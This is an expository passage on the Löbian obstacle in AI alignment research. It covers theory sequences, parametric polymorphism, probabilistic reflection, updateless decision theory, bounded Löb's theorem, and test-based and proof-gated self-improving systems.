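Logicians had also found sequences like Fallenstein's before. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a two-part theorem. First, there is a computable sequence of sound theories extending PA, each of which proves the next one consistent. Second, if PA can prove that every theory in a sequence proves the next one consistent, at least one of them is inconsistent. The naive sequence N(n) fails because PA can prove this about it. Both repairs avoid the problem by using a condition that PA can prove for each number separately but not for all numbers at once.

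A stricter limit applies to how much each theory can prove about the next. A theory is 1-consistent if every claim it proves of the form "some number passes this check" is true. It is 2-consistent if the same holds for claims of the form "there is a number x such that every number y passes this check". Pakhomov and Walsh proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) that there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

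The proof resembles the refutation of the naive sequence. Suppose such a sequence exists. The first theory is 2-consistent, so it stays consistent when we add the true facts about how the rest of the sequence behaves. It also proves that the second theory is 2-consistent. The first theory is therefore consistent with the claim that a sequence of this kind begins at the second theory. So the claim that such a sequence exists implies its own consistency with the base theory, and is therefore false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

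This limit doesn't apply to Herreshoff's theories because they aren't 2-consistent. They aren't even 1-consistent, since they prove the false claim that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Fallenstein's theories are sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is 2-consistent. So in an endless computable sequence, the theories can all be sound, or each can prove the full soundness schema for the next, but not both.

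Łełyk and Walsh cite a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent, which would let agents trust their successors about goals like the button. Their general method for building such sequences replaces the condition on ZF with the condition that existence claims with short enough proofs in a stronger theory have actual examples. An agent may have to find these examples before it can trust its successor, and they can be enormous, like the number of steps the Goodstein sequence from 4 takes to reach 0.

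Łełyk and Walsh show that some sequences that no computer can generate get past the limit at 2-consistency, depending on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic. This is little help to computable agents, because if each agent works out and writes its successor's program, a computer can generate the whole list of theories by following the chain from each agent to the next.

Walsh observes that all known endless descents use self-reference or other tricks, while the theories that mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by strength. Nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory, so this remains an observation and not a theorem. Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's sequences fit this pattern well, since they use a condition about contradictions in set theory that has nothing to do with the agents' work.

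### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other approach, called parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works without knowing what type of data it will receive. Here, the agents reason about a number κ without knowing what it is. Their theory, Tκ, consists of PA, a symbol κ for some natural number, and one axiom for each formula φ(x), which may itself mention κ:

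If κ > 0, then for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ−1 in place of κ.

Each agent acts only if Tκ proves that its action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose that κ is 3 and that a parent spends step 1 building a successor, which acts from step 2 onward. The parent must show that steps 1, 2 and 3 will be safe. It checks step 1 itself. The successor will act only if Tκ proves that the next κ steps, which are then steps 2, 3 and 4, are safe. The axiom replaces κ with κ−1, so the parent can rely on this proof only for steps 2 and 3, which are the steps it still needs. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, by checking step 2 and relying on the next agent for steps 3 and 4.

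The parent can give this argument without knowing that κ is 3. If κ is 0, it has no steps to check. Otherwise, it checks one step and relies on its successor for the remaining κ−1. The window of κ steps moves forward with each agent, so the chain never has to end, and no agent has a weaker theory than its parent.

Tκ is consistent because its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the added axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n+1. By induction, they are true for every value of κ. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Tκ proves only that if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent, and it can't prove that κ > 0.

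It also follows that the agents' actions are safe for longer than the agents can prove. If Tκ proves that an action is safe for κ steps, this must be true for every value of κ, so the action is safe forever. The agent can't draw this conclusion because it would need to know that its theory is true for every value of κ.

This construction limits both the agents' goals and their mathematics. They can pursue goals only over the next κ steps, so they can't aim for something to happen at some unspecified time. This limit also protects them from procrastination. If the goal is for a button to be pressed within κ+1 steps, an agent can achieve it by pressing now, but can't prove that waiting is acceptable, because κ might be 0. Tκ proves no more than PA about ordinary arithmetic, since any proof in Tκ must also work when κ is 0 and the added axioms are empty. It can prove Goodstein's theorem only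 on the condition that κ > 0, so its agents still couldn't switch on the machine that computes Goodstein sequences.

### Agents that all use PA

Agents can sometimes trust successors that use plain PA, with no extra axioms, if they know the order in which those successors will look for proofs. Consider an endless line of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Quitting is safe, and continuing is better, but only if no later agent explodes. Each agent has a fixed list of claims of the form "if I take this action, I will get this payoff". It takes the action in the first claim on the list that PA proves. (This is an idealized agent, which can always tell whether a proof exists.)

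Suppose that the first claim on every agent's list is that continuing will bring the payoff of a line that continues forever. If PA proves that all the agents will continue, it also proves this claim for each of them, and so they all continue. PA can prove this implication. Löb's theorem blocks self-trust in the approval proof, but here it creates self-trust, because it implies that PA proves that all the agents will continue.

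But suppose the next agent's list begins with a claim about exploding. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that claim, and the agent would explode. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this out, and the parent quits even though its successor would not have exploded. So whether an agent can trust its successor depends on what the successor happens to consider first, which has little to do with how well it chooses. The successful case also requires predicting exactly what every later agent will do, which the Vingean principle was meant to exclude.

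### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft gives four requirements for comparing the constructions, including three kinds of trust. Indefinitely tiling trust means that each agent can approve its successor, with no limit on the length of the chain. Reflective trust is an agent's trust in its own reasoning, including theorems it proved earlier. Naturalistic trust extends this to other reasoners the agent finds in its environment, whether or not it built them.

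The remaining requirement, reflectively coherent quantified belief, comes from the mathematician Nik Weaver. If an agent believes it can prove φ(n) for each n, it should also believe that φ(n) holds for every n. PA fails this requirement for Goodstein's theorem, since it proves that each case is provable but doesn't prove the theorem.

The constructions can meet Weaver's requirement only in part, because no consistent agent that uses ordinary logic and a theory T containing PA can meet it fully. For any sentence φ and any number p, T proves "if p encodes a proof of φ in T, then φ", because either p encodes such a proof and T proves φ, or it doesn't and T proves that it doesn't. PA can prove that this holds for every p. To meet the requirement, the agent would then have to conclude that if some p encodes a proof of φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T would prove φ. Since φ could be any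 sentence, T would be inconsistent.

| Requirement | Herreshoff's sequence | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely tiling trust | Yes, for any goal | Yes, for goals about the next κ steps |
| Reflectively coherent quantified belief | Only for what the next theory proves | Only if κ > 0, and with κ−1 in place of κ |
| Reflective trust | No, an agent can trust only later theories | In part, with the same restriction on κ |
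| Naturalistic trust | Only for reasoners that use later theories | For any reasoner that uses Tκ, with the same restriction on κ |

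## What the result does and does not show about AI

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied one sharp difficulty as a first step toward understanding how a way of making decisions could stably reproduce itself. In a footnote to their draft, they say they don't think a Gödel-like difficulty will block AI, and they don't recommend using the formalism to build an AI. They also don't suppose that a realistic self-modifying agent, with limited computing power and uncertain beliefs, would be this model scaled up with some probabilities added.

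An agent that reasons in PA+1 can certify a successor that reasons in PA, but a consistent agent of this kind can't prove that its own theory is sound. Later writers sometimes overstate this limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats it as ruling out full certification of a successor.

### Using a theory without proving it sound

An agent that acts on proofs in T already relies on T, whether or not it can prove T sound. People do the same when they use arithmetic without first proving it consistent. This suggests a simple solution in which the agent holds the belief that T is sound outside the theory, as part of how it relates its formulas to the world, and applies that belief to proofs from any source. The agent would then give a successor's proof as much weight as one of its own.

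In the tiling-agents model, this agent can build a successor only after proving that doing so leads to the goal or the default. If its outside belief that T is sound plays no part in that proof, it still cannot get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". If it may use the belief as a premise, it in effect reasons in T+1, which is T plus the statement that T is sound. It can then approve a successor that relies on T alone, but not one that also holds the outside belief. By Löb's theorem, a belief broad enough to cover itself as well would make the agent's reasoning inconsistent.

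The proposal does work for a narrower task, in which the successor only has to find proofs in T and hand them over. The parent can check each proof and reach the same conclusion, so it needs no general statement about T, and the successor's beliefs don't matter. But a successor that acts on its own will use proofs that the parent never sees.

Even the step from T to T+1 may need more support than it seems to. Many logicians hold that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its soundness, then to the soundness of the resulting theory, and so on. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, raises an "overthinking objection" that, on this view, a reasonable theory could commit its user to a contradiction.

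One of Halbach's examples adds a predicate "is true" to PA, with rules for how truth behaves under "not", "and" and "for every", including in sentences that themselves contain "is true". The resulting theory proves nothing new about numbers, and it is a natural setting for showing that logic never leads from truths to falsehoods. We can extend this theory by adding the statement that everything it proves is true, then do the same for the new theory, and so on. After any finite number of rounds, all the theorems about numbers are still true. But the union of all these theories contradicts its own soundness schema. An agent that started with the first theory and always went from using a theory to believing it sound would end up able to prove anything.

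The step from T to T+1 is safe for PA if, as almost everyone believes, PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers. Halbach suspects that the justification for such steps comes entirely from this kind of extra knowledge. On this view, people imagine a structure that satisfies the axioms, or bring in a theory of truth, construct an informal soundness proof, and then forget what they added. If that is right, an agent that moves from T to T+1 has made a new assumption that its acceptance of T doesn't justify.

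### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, but real agents have to act on uncertain beliefs. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz asked how fully a system that assigns probabilities to sentences can represent its own probabilities.

A system that assigns probabilities to sentences can't know its own probabilities exactly. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1", where P(G) is the probability that the system gives to G. If P(G) were less than 1, a system with exact knowledge would be certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. But if P(G) were 1, the system would be certain of that too, and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

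Christiano and his coauthors ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle says that for any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system then knows each of its probabilities to within any error we choose, but not exactly. In the example, P(G) is 1. The system is certain that P(G) is above 0.999, and above every other fraction less than 1, but it is also certain that P(G) is less than 1. This last belief is wrong, but by less than any positive fraction. They proved that for any consistent starting theory, some assignment of probabilities obeys the principle, but the proof gives no practical way to compute it.

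This is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent, and Fallenstein and Soares reported that it brings back the procrastination paradox. To see why, suppose that pressing the button slightly reduces utility. Each agent in an endless line then waits if P gives at least a 99% probability that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses.

1. Suppose that agent n presses. Then the probability of a press after agent n is below 99%.
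2. The probability of a press after agent n+1 can't be higher, so it is below 99% too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this, so it is certain that agent n+1 will press.
4. But that would be a press after agent n, so the probability in line 1 is 100%, which is a contradiction.

No agent ever presses the button, although each assigns at least a 99% probability to a later press. Using probabilities removes the contradiction that full self-trust causes in a proof-based agent, but an agent can still trust its later self too much.

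### Agents that maximize expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. It also changes the question from when an agent may approve a successor to whether an agent would ever strictly prefer to modify itself. If the agent wouldn't, its design tiles.

Ordinary ways of maximizing expected utility fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the agent would rather turn itself into one that pays.

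Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. It calculates expected utilities from its prior, the probabilities it started with, so it pays the $10 without having to modify itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove easily that this version tiles, provided that the environment rewards only what an agent does and not how it thinks. But with a single choice, no later decision is left to trust, and the agent has to settle every future action in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle. Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses separately at each observation. It needs five assumptions:

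- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action fixes what the agent will do at exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking the same later action anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of actions, one now and one later. If the agent knows only that its later action will be the one its own calculation picks for that pair, it still expects at least the value of the best pair.
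- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action it would choose separately is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as a certain pair of ordinary actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least that much if its later action comes from its own calculation of the best pair. By Action Coordination, its usual rule would select the same action. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it already expects to follow that rule, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

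Action Coordination excludes cases where the agent is right not to trust itself. In one such case, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects to choose red the other time, it does better by choosing red too, though it would earn more if it could force the other choice to be green.

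The result depends even more on Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Much like the soundness schema in the approval proof, it lets the agent go from "my later self will calculate that this is best" to "this will be as good as the best". The assumption doesn't lead to a contradiction through Löb's theorem, but the proof gives no reason why an agent with limited computing power would satisfy it. The assumptions also require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The framework of Christiano and his coauthors could make these coherent, but no real computer could run it. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

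In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The agent now gives every action some chance of disrupting its own computation, rather than treating self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work. Demski and Anson Berns have also been studying trust between logical inductors, systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute for longer. In *What Comes with Cheap Math*, Demski (2026) explains that such a system can represent human scientific progress or a series of improving AIs, so one can ask formally when people would be justified in trusting an AI. So far this model ignores self-fulfilling predictions and doesn't use updateless agents.

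### Limits on proof length

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, say k characters. For any particular k, T does prove that if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ is true, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. But a parent that checked them all would have done all its successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. The parent needs a general argument that doesn't depend on listing the proofs.

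Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem (2019) limits such arguments. Let φ[k] be a series of statements, one for each number k. Suppose that T proves the following for every k above some starting point:

If φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters, then φ[k].

Then for every large enough k, φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters. So if a parent had a general argument of this form for trusting its successors' proofs about an action, T would already prove the action safe, whether or not it was safe. Limiting proof length does not by itself remove the obstacle.

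Critch's theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system's efficiency. One is that T can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the theorem still holds if the second proof's length grows as a fixed power of the first's.

The bounded theorem can also help agents to trust each other. Take two copies of a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy reads the other's code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate. Critch's theorem applies to statements of this kind, so for large enough k the proof exists. *Math for AI safety*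 (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine. Each copy relies on a proof about one particular action, which it has found and checked itself, so it doesn't have to believe that everything its theory proves is true.

### Testing successors

Most self-improving systems don't prove anything about their successors. The older ideal was the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a machine that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody found a feasible way to build one.

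Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Godel Machine*. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and these modify their own code to produce new agents. The system tests the new agents on coding tasks and keeps only the ones that still work. It keeps weaker agents as well as the best one because a weaker agent may have better descendants. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, its agents' score rose from 20% to 50%.

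The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here, because no agent has to judge another's reasoning. The agents can change their own code, but not the process that selects parents and maintains the archive. The drawback is that tests give evidence only about situations like the ones tested. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system's true score falls because its proxy differs from its objective, even though the system never modifies its goals.

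Later systems have moved closer to the questions in the tiling-agents model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which assesses an agent together with its descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that produces their modifications. If agents could also edit the tests, the problem of trusting a successor would return, because something would have to decide whether the new tests were good.

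### Modifications that carry proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues that proofs are becoming practical for self-modifying systems. Programming languages that let programs rewrite their own interpreter date back to the 1980s, but these programs were so hard to reason about that the field turned to safer designs. Amin proposes requiring a proof with every modification. Any person or program, including a language model, may propose a change, but a small trusted program called the gate checks the proof and rejects the change if the proof fails.

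In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter that can change its own rule for applying functions. The gate accepts a change only with a proof that the new rule extends the old one without altering what already worked. The proof must be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

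This is the suggester-verifier idea with a working proof checker. The gate's standards can change too, but only if another gate one level up approves. The obstacle doesn't arise because the proof checker stays outside the system. If the system were to replace its checker, it might prove that the new one accepts only valid proofs in the same theory, but it could not prove in that theory that the conclusions of all those proofs are true. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and which systems and gates can't work together.

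Producing proofs is no longer the limit it was in 2013, when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted that proofs about large systems needed human guidance. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after finding the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge still guided the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as describing how this guidance continued until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

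That makes Amin's proposal more practical, but a proof that an action is safe also depends on a description of the world. In the work on logical inductors, Demski several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed to have shown and what Lean had verified. Demski points out that even when the two match, Lean can't check whether the model of the world is a good one.

Better proof search doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, because Löb's theorem is about which proofs exist. If PA doesn't already prove an action safe, even an agent that instantly finds every proof in PA won't find a proof that "if PA proves this action safe, then it is safe", because PA has no such proof. Lean's underlying theory has the same limitation.
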